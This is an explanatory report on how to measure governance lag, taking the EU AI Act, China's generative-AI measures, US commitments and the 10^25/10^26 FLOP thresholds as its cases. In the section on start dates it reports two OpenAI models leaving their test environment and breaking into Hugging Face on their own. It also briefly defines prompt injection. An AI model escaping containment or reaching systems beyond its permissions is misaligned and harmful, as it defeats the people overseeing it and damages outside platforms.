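# Measuring the lag between frontier AI model releases and governance responses

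## Which start date, end date and clock define a governance lag

A governance lag is the time between a development in artificial intelligence (AI) and the government rule that deals with it. The complaint that law and institutions adapt more slowly than technology changes is older than AI and is known as the pacing problem. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) pairs it with the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to shape before anyone fully knows its consequences and harder to control once they are visible. Both ideas help explain why a lag might exist, but measuring it requires two dates and a unit. The choice of dates can even change which came first, the technology or the rule. The European Union's AI Act came 23 months before OpenAI's GPT-4 or 41 months after it, depending on which stage of the legislation one counts.

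Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at their release. GPT-4, a large language model, was a frontier model when it was released in March 2023. Lawmakers have often tried to identify these models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP here always refers to a total, not a speed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the AI Act presumes that a model belongs to its most strictly regulated class. Developers reach that total in months by running thousands of chips at once.

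With those terms in place, the definition is a subtraction:

governance lag = date of the governance step − trigger date

The trigger date is the date of the event that starts the count, such as a model's release. The lag is positive if the governance step came after the trigger and negative if it came before.

Liu, who writes about robots and other machines that carry AI into the physical world, defines a governance lag more broadly, as both a delay and a "capability mismatch", so the response must also be able to address the consequences of the change. That requirement is fair, since a rule can be prompt but useless. But a delay and a mismatch cannot be combined into one number, so it is better to measure the delay first and then ask whether the rule covered the change it lagged behind. The second question matters a good deal for GPT-4 and the AI Act.

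### The stages of a rule as end dates

A law develops in stages over years, so the table compares the dates of the AI Act's main stages with the release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Fortune, 2023; Willison, 2023, a blog post quoting OpenAI's announcement the same day).

| Stage of the AI Act | Date | Days from GPT-4 | Months | What the stage shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 21 April 2021 | −692 | −23 | Attention |
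| Political agreement | 9 December 2023 | 270 | 9 | Commitment |
| Enactment (Council decision) | 21 May 2024 | 434 | 14 | Commitment, now final |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 506 | 17 | A law on the books, few duties yet |
| Application of the rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 872 | 29 | Legal duty |
| Enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 | 1,237 | 41 | Possible constraint |
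| First information requests | 24 August 2026 | 1,259 | 41 | Actual constraint |

The AI Act was proposed on 21 April 2021, 692 days before GPT-4's release (365 days to 21 April 2022, plus 327). The first request, dated 24 August 2026, falls 1,259 days after the release (1,096 days for three years that include the leap year 2024, plus 163). The whole span from proposal to first request is 1,951 days, or about five years and four months, and people differ on which point in it they mean by "the AI Act".

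A proposal is evidence that officials were paying attention, but it binds nobody, and its text can change completely before a vote. *AI Act implementation timeline* (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists the chapter on general-purpose models among the changes the Council and the Parliament made to the Commission's draft. So the figure of −692 days compares GPT-4 with a text that had no chapter on models like GPT-4.

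Counts of policy documents have the same limitation. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) assessed 684 US federal documents, both enacted and proposed, and call what they measured "documentary attention". For nearly every type of risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it described governance measures in any detail. They also found that enacted texts had taken up to 664 days to get from proposal to enactment. The 664-day case was a flood research fellowship, and another, AI training for procurement staff, took 445 days. Such small measures are weak evidence about frontier models, but they show how much a lag can shrink when it is counted from the proposal. For the AI Act, the interval from proposal to enactment was 1,126 days.

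Political agreement comes when the negotiators settle the substance. Companies can begin to plan around it, though no duty exists yet. Enactment makes the commitment final, but it has several candidate dates. The Act's preamble (European Union, 2024) gives 13 March 2024 for the Parliament's position and 21 May for the Council's decision. The regulation is dated 13 June, which is the date Smuha uses in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, and the Official Journal published it on 12 July. These dates fall 365 to 486 days after GPT-4's release. The Council's decision is the sensible choice, because after it the text needed no further vote to become law.

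The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, the twentieth day after its publication, as its *Article 113* prescribes. Most of the Act did not bind anyone on that date, because the same article spreads the start of its provisions over several years. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* runs from the first prohibitions in February 2025 to the rules for AI inside regulated products in August 2028. Even the prohibitions start on two different dates. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, eight took effect in February 2025 and a ninth takes effect in December 2026. The date the Act "applied" therefore depends on the provision. For frontier models, the relevant provisions are in the chapter on general-purpose models, which took effect on 2 August 2025.

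Even on that date, the obligations did not yet apply to GPT-4. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* puts the deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 in 2027. A model of GPT-4's age therefore had no deadline until at least day 1,389. The 872-day lag runs from GPT-4's release to the date the obligations began for its kind of model.

For the first year these duties carried no penalties. Article 113 delayed the article on fines, and the chapter on enforcement took effect only on the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, could then demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes to it or take it off the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* puts the fine for ignoring a request for information or an evaluation at up to 3 percent of global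 annual turnover. Before these powers took effect, the European Commission explained that the AI Office had been receiving information and holding technical compliance dialogues with developers since 2025, and that in one important way nothing would change. The constraint on developers therefore grew more gradually between 2025 and 2026 than the statute's dates suggest.

The last stage is the first use of a power against somebody. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers began. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed them two days later. A request for documents is a mild constraint, but it still counts as one because it is backed by a fine.

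Liu offers a usable test for deciding which of these dates ends the lag. A response is substantive if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory review, starts a funded programme or delivers material help. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. The 2021 proposal fails this test, so the AI Act's lag behind GPT-4 cannot be negative under it. The test does not specify whether an obligation is "enforceable" from the day it applies or only from the day somebody can enforce it, and for the AI Act those days are a year apart. No end date seems to suit every purpose. The dates of proposals and agreements are relevant to whether legislators anticipated general-purpose AI, while August 2026 is relevant to whether developers faced a risk of enforcement.

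### Events that can start the count

A model's release is the usual starting point because it is public and dated, but the model can exist for months before it. In the announcement that Willison quotes, OpenAI said it had spent six months aligning GPT-4 (adjusting its behaviour after the main training), so a working model existed by about September 2022. Counting from then adds roughly 181 days to every figure in the table, which puts the proposal 511 days before that date and the first information requests 1,440 days after it.

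A model's release date also depends on where it is released and to whom. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the AI governance research centre GovAI, found that Meta had delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and about 15 percent in the UK. In the first five months of 2026, no developer held back a publicly released model from either market, but several models went only to selected organisations. A model that a few dozen companies can use already matters to a regulator concerned with cyberattacks but hardly matters yet to one concerned with consumer chatbots. For recent models, a definition of "release" therefore needs to specify whether it means first access by anyone outside the developer or first access by the public.

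Measuring the lag from the date a model crosses a compute threshold looks more objective, since it uses the same quantity as the law. But developers often don't disclose their training compute, so that date tends to rest on an outsider's estimate. Legislators can also set a threshold that some models have already passed, in which case the crossing predates the threshold.

A third possible start date is when a risk was first documented. Failure First, a small independent project, has proposed a Governance Lag Index that measures from that point. Its leading case is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a model will read. The project dates the first empirical documentation to September 2022 and found no enforced law against the problem by March 2026, more than 40 months later. It calls the index a proposal that needs validation, and prompt injection illustrates the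 need because the length of its lag depends on how a law is interpreted. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce a general duty on developers of the most capable models to reduce large-scale risks, but it is open to interpretation whether that duty counts as a rule about prompt injection. Another drawback of starting at first documentation is that researchers document many risks, most of which never need their own law.

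Lags are shortest when they are counted from an incident. As 高 reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. The AI Office sent its first requests between 24 and 54 days later, depending on which day in July OpenAI confirmed the incident. An official could therefore claim a response within eight weeks, while a critic counting from GPT-4's release could claim a lag of three and a half years for the same requests. Both figures are correct, but the official is assuming that the incident caused the requests. Borak says only that they followed several hacking incidents. The AI Office sent them to more than 30 companies and also asked how those companies train their models, which looks more like the start of a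 supervision programme than a reply to one event.

All these starting points assume that a rule responds to a particular event, but legislation on frontier models often does not. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act covers a class of models, general-purpose models with systemic risk, rather than named products. It presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that define the class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Its explanation of the law ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". The class therefore changes with the technology, and the law covers qualifying models from the day they reach the market, even if they did not exist when the Council voted.

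Because the AI Act covers a class of models, it can be late for one model and early for another. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The Act had entered into force 371 days before that release and its model rules had applied 5 days before it, but the enforcement powers came 360 days after it. GPT-4 is a harder test of the Act's timing because it appeared while the Act was still being negotiated. A fair account should therefore give the lag for more than one model.

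### Months, generations, compute and capability as clocks

Two dates give a lag in days, but whether 872 days is long depends on how much changed in the meantime. The clock, the unit used to express the lag, can account for that change.

*Months* are the simplest clock because calculating them takes only the two dates. They also allow comparison with other fields of law, but a quiet year counts the same as a turbulent one.

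The *model generations* clock counts changes in the main source of capability, and three generations matter for this record. GPT-4-class models owe their ability mostly to the scale of their training. Reasoning models have learned to work through long chains of steps before they answer, so part of their ability comes from computing power used at that point. Autonomous agents carry out long tasks with software tools, taking many actions between human instructions. The AI Act entered into force while GPT-4-class models were still the frontier. About six weeks later OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and by the time the enforcement powers began, agents had broken into Hugging Face. On this clock, the Act entered into force zero generations late and its enforcement began two generations late. The measure is coarse, since the lag of zero generations lasted 17 months. The generations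 also overlap, so their boundaries are partly a matter of judgement.

Version numbers are an unreliable substitute, though they look finer, because companies choose them and the steps between them vary widely. GPT-5 came 877 days after GPT-4, but GPT-5.1 followed GPT-5 in less than 100. Hung and colleagues come close to counting in versions when they compare the 664-day delay with that shorter interval. By that measure, the fellowship in flood research was more than six releases late. A count of GPT numbers would also miss the largest technical change of the period, o1-preview, which started a new generation between GPT-4 and GPT-5 under a name outside the numbered series, yet it would include GPT-5.1.

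*Growth in training compute* compares the largest training run at the date of the governance step with the largest at the trigger date. If the largest run grows by a factor g each year, a lag of L years corresponds to growth by g^L. If g were 4, a value chosen only for illustration, the 506 days to the AI Act's entry into force would correspond to growth of about 7 times, and the 1,237 days to its enforcement powers to about 110 times. The longer lag is 2.4 times the shorter one in months but 16 times in compute, because growth compounds, so the last year of delay adds far more compute than the first. This clock measures only training compute, so it misses the compute a reasoning model uses to answer questions and improvements that let developers reach the same ability with less compute.

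*Growth in measured capability* tries to capture the result directly, by defining the lag as the difference in score between the best model available at the trigger date and the best available at the date of the step. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) similarly measured how far academic studies of AI trail the technology, using points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many tests and sets GPT-5 at 150. Across 12,668 papers, the median study tested models 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which are one major version and one size class apart, differ by 7.9 points.

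The same study suggests that a better unit won't make up for poor dates. Only 18.4 percent of the papers available in full text stated when the researchers had run their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the date for most of the rest. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure. The estimates may not explain all of the difference, because researchers who report their dates may be more careful in other ways too. Legal dates are much better documented, but the dates on which models first existed or first crossed a threshold are often no better documented than the test dates in these papers.

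### Open cases, moving dates and repealed rules

Some steps have not happened yet. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November 2026 that the Commission was sending OpenAI and Anthropic further questions while campaigners urged it to go on to evaluations and fines. It mentioned no fine under the model rules. If none had been issued by then, the lag from GPT-4 to the first fine is at least 1,351 days. Statisticians call an open case like this a censored observation. Leaving such cases out makes governments look faster than they are, because the slowest steps are the most likely to be missing. For example, if two laws have lags of 10 and 20 months and a third is still open after 40, the average of the finished ones is 15 months, but the average of all three cannot be below 23. The median is safer because it is 20 months however long the open case runs.

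A date in a statute can change before it arrives. In June 2025, Marcelin and Killmayer wrote that the obligations for high-risk AI systems, those in sensitive uses such as hiring or credit scoring, would take effect in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal nine days before that deadline, postponed them to December 2027 for uses listed in the AI Act and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A lag measured to a future date is therefore a forecast, and for the listed uses the 2025 forecast was 16 months too early.

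A governance response that is later repealed still has a lag, but the record should also include how long the response lasted. President Trump revoked the October 2023 US executive order on AI in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. Recording only its lag behind GPT-4 would show a prompt US response but omit that the order no longer binds anyone. A vetoed bill has a lag to proposal but none to enactment. It should not be counted as still pending, because it can no longer become law, and a successor bill with similar wording starts its own count.

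## Rules drafted before GPT-4 and the first responses to it, April 2021 to September 2023

The claim that the EU was ahead of frontier AI rests mainly on the European Commission's April 2021 proposal. Whether the claim is true depends on what the proposal would have required of a company like OpenAI.

### A proposal about uses of AI

The European Commission modelled its proposal on EU product safety law. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* sorts uses of AI into those with an unacceptable risk, which the law would ban, those with a high risk, and those with a low or minimal risk. Whether a system was high-risk depended on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A program sold for screening job applicants, for example, was high-risk, so its provider would have had to manage risks, check the quality of the training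 data, build in human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before selling it.

GPT-4 had no intended purpose in this sense, because OpenAI offered it for almost anything people do with text. The 2021 proposal would therefore have required little of OpenAI beyond telling people they were dealing with a machine and avoiding banned practices such as subliminal manipulation. The duty to label artificial content would not have applied to GPT-4's text, because it covered only images, audio and video.

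The heavier duties would have applied to OpenAI's customers. A firm that built a hiring tool on GPT-4 would have been the provider of a high-risk system, and its training data would have had to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The firm could not have shown this, since OpenAI did not publish what data it had used. The Commission could not have added GPT-4 itself to the list of high-risk systems, because Article 7 of the proposal allowed it to add only systems intended for use in one of the eight areas already listed, and a general-purpose model is not intended for any particular area.

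The 2021 design has a reasonable defence. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for a think-tank project that Amazon and Microsoft supported, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue that lawmakers could conceivably have kept it. They reason that a model does harm only once somebody builds it into a system and uses it, so the law could have held the system's provider responsible whichever model the system used. On this view, the proposal was ahead of GPT-4 wherever customers used the model for hiring or credit scoring.

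Meyers and colleagues also explain why lawmakers abandoned the design. Companies building on models said they could not take responsibility for risks inside the model, and model developers said the same about risks that appeared only in someone else's product. Lawmakers also came to believe that some risks came from the models themselves, however they were used. If that belief is right, the 2021 proposal was early for AI in hiring but did not address GPT-4 as a model.

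The omission is hard to attribute to bad timing, because OpenAI had opened GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, to outside developers in June 2020, ten months before the Commission published its proposal.

### The Council's position was ready before ChatGPT

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The position's new rules on general-purpose AI were written before that release, so they were not a reaction to the chatbot. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reported that member states were discussing a draft on such systems on 17 May 2022. By September, the Council of the EU's *EU Council AI Act third presidency compromise* (2022) had a separate title for them. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal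 for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the final wording on 18 November, 12 days before ChatGPT's release, and sent it without changes to ministers, who adopted the position in December, as a Council of the EU press release confirms.

The European Parliament was slower to take up general-purpose AI. Its first draft report, from April 2022, had no amendments on the subject, according to *IMCO-LIBE draft report*, a note from the digital policy think tank Open Future.

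The Council's definition would have covered GPT-4. It included systems whose providers intended them to perform generally applicable functions, such as question answering and translation. If such a system could be used as a high-risk system or as part of one, its provider would have had to meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements, assess its own conformity, keep technical documentation available for ten years, and give information to companies building high-risk products on the system.

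Two provisions weakened this considerably. The duties would have started only once the Commission had adopted implementing acts, detailed secondary rules adapting the requirements to general-purpose systems. The Commission would have had up to 18 months after the law entered into force to adopt them. The Act eventually entered into force on 1 August 2024, so the deadline would have been 1 February 2026, six months after the actual rules for general-purpose models began to apply.

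The other weakness was an exemption for providers whose instructions explicitly excluded all high-risk uses. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse. OpenAI would probably have struggled to meet that condition with a public chatbot, but the wording was loose enough for it to argue that it had.

BusinessEurope, a business lobby, objected that even this went too far. It argued that broad regulation of general-purpose AI contradicted the law's risk-based approach and that the Commission's April 2021 draft "did not include" it. The lobby was right about the draft, which is further evidence against treating April 2021 as the date when the EU anticipated GPT-4. The Council's position is a better candidate because it came 98 days before GPT-4 and covered general-purpose AI, although it was only a negotiating position and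 left most details of the duties for later.

### Parliament's duties for foundation models

The Parliament was still drafting its text when GPT-4 came out, so that text can count as a response. The *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023) is a negotiating draft dated 14 April, one month after the model's release. It introduced the term "foundational model" for an AI system trained on broad data at scale and adaptable to many different tasks. It also defined "large training runs" as those needing computing resources above "a very high threshold", but gave no number.

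Two committees approved a fuller version on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The whole Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

This text put duties directly on the developer of a model, regardless of how the model was used. According to the European Parliament's press release on the committee vote, developers would have had to assess and mitigate risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and to register their models in an EU database. Developers of generative models, with GPT named as an example, would also have had to disclose that content was AI-generated, design the model not to generate illegal content, and publish summaries of the copyrighted data used in training. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's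 AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* called these duties perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts.

OpenAI's obligations differed greatly between the three texts. Under the Commission's proposal, it would have had to give users a notice, and under the Council's position, it could try to opt out. Under the Parliament's text, it would have had to do the risk work before putting GPT-4 on the European market and then disclose something about its training data, which it had declined to do. In *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, an analysis of the May draft, the law firm Fieldfisher judged that models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market at once had the draft been in force. That assumes no transition period, which such a law would normally include, but it is still a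 fair indication of how far the draft went beyond what developers were doing.

None of this bound anyone in 2023. The Parliament's vote only opened negotiations with the Council and the Commission. The law firm Sidley, in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), expected the Act to become law around December 2023 or January 2024, which was several months too early. Peters (2023), in *European Parliament Reaches Agreement on its Version of the Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, correctly wrote that even a quickly adopted law would apply in 2025 at the earliest. So three months after GPT-4's release, it was already clear that the EU would have no binding AI Act duties for at least another year and a half.

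### China's interim measures

China had binding rules on generative AI about five months after GPT-4's release. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April 2023, 28 days after the release, and took comments until 10 May. It approved the measures at an internal meeting on 23 May. The CAC and six other agencies published the final text, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, on 13 July. The measures took effect on 15 August, 154 days after GPT-4's release and 126 days after the draft.

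China's interim measures on generative AI apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawfully sourced training data, label some generated content, handle complaints and prevent their services from producing content the state prohibits. They are also legally responsible for the output as its producers. The April 2023 draft and the final July version both required content to reflect "core socialist values", but the Cyberspace Administration of China softened much of the rest between the two.

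| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Development and use without a public service | No explicit exemption | Exempt |
| Training data | Provider guarantees that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider takes effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Provider takes effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
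| Users' identity | Provider must verify real identities | Requirement dropped |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no three-month limit |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Before any service to the public | Only for services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
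| Penalties where no other law provides one | Warnings, suspension and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, orders to correct and suspension, but no fine |

Several of the April requirements were nearly impossible for developers of large language models to meet, because no developer can guarantee that billions of pages of training text are true or that a chatbot's answers always will be. The July wording requires effort instead of results, so companies could comply with it, but violations are harder to identify.

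The measures had little effect on GPT-4, because OpenAI did not offer its services in China. They applied to Chinese companies such as Baidu, which had unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4. The lag is 152 days counted from that date, but −16 days counted from 31 August, when Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the general public after regulators had approved it. For Chinese users of Chinese chatbots, the binding rule came first, partly because the regulator controlled when companies could launch.

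An even earlier Chinese rule complicates the claim that the EU was ahead. The CAC's provisions on "deep synthesis", its term for content that algorithms generate or alter, took effect on 10 January 2023, 63 days before GPT-4's release. No part of the AI Act was in force by then. The provisions cover generated text and question-and-answer dialogue as well as fake video, but not the dangerous capabilities that later laws on frontier models address.

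China moved faster mainly because of the type of rule it used, which the CAC could write and adopt without going through a legislature. The CAC also relied on existing statutes for most of the penalties, and companies already had to file their algorithms with it under rules from 2022. The AI Act needed agreement between the Parliament and the Council, and the Council alone took 594 days to settle its position. The statute could do more once it passed, since it could create a new regulator and fines tied to a company's worldwide turnover, while the CAC's final text contained no new fine. The CAC also had a narrower task, adding to an existing system of content control, while the EU was trying to write rules for AI across the economy.

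European authorities could act just as fast when they already had the legal powers. On 30 March 2023, 16 days after GPT-4's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy until late April. The authority used the EU's general data protection law, which had applied since 2018. Its order addressed privacy and child protection in ChatGPT rather than the capabilities of GPT-4.

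### Voluntary commitments in the United States

The US government took a third route, seeking voluntary commitments from companies. On 21 July 2023, 129 days after GPT-4's release, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight of them. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, to share information about risks, and to publish reports on their models' capabilities and limits. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined on 12 September.

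These commitments do not count as a substantive response under Liu's test because they changed no enforceable obligation, opened no formal review and funded no programme. Breaking a public promise carried some legal risk, since the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers, but the agency already had that power and the commitments were voluntary.

The case for counting these promises is that they were specific and came from the companies that mattered most. A promise to test a model for particular dangers before release can change what a developer does, and outsiders can hold the company to it. But it is hard to tell which conduct was new. OpenAI had already brought in outside experts to test GPT-4 before releasing it, so its promise to test partly described what it was already doing.

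The scope of the commitments is a bigger problem for measuring a lag. Where they refer to particular models, they cover only those more powerful overall than any released at the time, and the text lists GPT-4 among the released models. The government's most visible early response to GPT-4 therefore did not cover GPT-4. The testing promises applied only to models not yet released, so the lag for each of those models is negative by definition, although the promises were not legally binding.

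It seems best to record the 129-day lag to the companies' voluntary commitments separately from lags to legal requirements. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The United States still had no binding federal rule on frontier models at the end of September 2023, so the lag to such a rule could not yet be measured.

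## How the 10^25 and 10^26 compute thresholds were set, October to December 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, 230 days after GPT-4's release. The order began the US move from voluntary promises to legal duties. Forty days later, EU negotiators reached their political agreement on the AI Act. Both texts use training compute to identify the most capable models, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in the United States and 10^25 FLOP in the EU.

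### The US order

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial production for national defence. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". Each company had to report its training plans, how it protected the training process and model weights against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model (Federal Register, 2023). Until the standards agency NIST issued guidance on red-team tests, the reports had to include the results of any that the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. The reporting duty did not require a company to pass the tests or to hold back a model that failed one.

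The order's general definition covered models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Companies could have disputed whether a model fitted that description. For the reporting duty, the order therefore used an interim compute threshold until the Commerce Department could define technical conditions. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the threshold alone determined whether a general-purpose model was reportable, regardless of its capabilities.

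Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report. Running at full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the 10^26 threshold in a million seconds, or about 12 days.

The order's reporting section gives no reason for choosing 10^26. The closest explanation on record came from an unnamed senior official, quoted by CIO Dive, who said the threshold would "not catch any system currently on the market" and was meant for the next generation of models. MeriTalk's *White House Acting Aggressively to Fulfill AI EO* reports that the official also said it would not affect systems trained by graduate students or professors. These remarks explain why the threshold was high, but not why it was 10^26 rather than 5 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26.

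The White House seems to have adopted a figure, 10^26, that policy researchers were already using, though no official has confirmed its source. In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) call the number arbitrary, but their comparison of definitions shows it in two other texts from 2023, one by Alstott and the other *Frontier AI Regulation* by Anderljung and colleagues.

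### The EU agreement

The December agreement set the "very high threshold" in the Parliament's April draft at 10^25. At a press conference on the Monday after the deal, the Commission said it had chosen the criterion to include important generative models, according to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act rules*. The Commission also indicated that negotiators had not discussed whether existing models met the criterion, and that companies were best placed to work this out. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because choosing a number that includes the important models requires some idea of how much compute those models used.

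The EU AI Act's preamble justifies the use of compute but not the specific number. *Recital 111* describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" at the time the law entered into force, and 10^25 as an initial threshold. The European Commission's later question-and-answer document, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, says the threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far, and estimates that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. This explains roughly where the EU wanted to set the threshold, but no published calculation leads to 10^25. The computer scientist Sara Hooker objected in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that none of the policies justified its choice of number over a smaller or larger one.

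### Two ways to estimate training compute

A developer can count its own operations, but outsiders usually have to estimate them. If they know the size of the model and of its training data, they can use a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

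Meta published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and 38 percent of the US one. The Commission's own guidance fits the same rule. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens.

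When a developer keeps those inputs secret, an outsider can start from the hardware instead:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. It is always below 100 percent, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second and would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full utilisation. In another of the Commission's examples, a model used 370,000 hours on Nvidia's newer H100 chips and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 490 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly half the H100's rated speed.

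OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP from the hardware and the length of the training run. A single A100 running at full speed would need about 110,000 weeks to do this much computation. At an illustrative utilisation of one third, 25,000 A100s would need a little over 13 weeks.

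Epoch AI labels the estimate of GPT-4's training compute low-precision and its figure for Llama 3.1 405B high-precision. GPT-4 still looks fairly safely above the EU threshold of 10^25. Utilisation would have to be below 16 percent for the total to fall under it, given the illustrative number of chips and weeks. Gupta and colleagues list a separate outside estimate of 2.2 × 10^25.

If even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI infers compute from a model's scores on standard tests. When it checked this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can change whether a model near a threshold is counted as above or below it. Inflection, a US start-up, said its Inflection-2.5 model had used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. Forty percent of the estimate for GPT-4 is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. Epoch AI still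 puts the model at 10^25 because it performed better than its predecessor, for which Inflection had reported that amount.

### What each threshold covered when it was drawn

The table shows five prominent models from 2023. The first three estimates come from Epoch AI, and the other two from the list by Gupta and colleagues.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the figure | Multiple of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
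|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | 5.0 × 10^25 | Hardware details and test scores | 5.0 | 50% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware and training time | 2.1 | 21% |
| Inflection-2 (Inflection) | 1.0 × 10^25 | Developer's own figure | 1.0 | 10% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 3.9 × 10^24 | Outside estimate | 0.39 | 4% |
| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | 3.8 × 10^24 | Outside estimate | 0.38 | 4% |

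No known model reached 10^26. GPT-4 was the only model on the market clearly above 10^25, not counting its later version, GPT-4 Turbo. Inflection-2 was at exactly 10^25, and the Act requires more than that. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra three days before the EU agreement but did not release it until February 2024. Claude 2, one of GPT-4's main rivals, appears to have been well below the threshold, so even at the start 10^25 did not cover every leading developer.

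Heim and Koessler describe the US threshold as above the frontier and the EU threshold as at it. A threshold above the frontier focuses oversight on the models whose abilities are hardest to predict, but it can miss models that are already dangerous. Setting the threshold at the frontier lets officials check companies' claims about current models, though it risks burdening some that turn out to be harmless.

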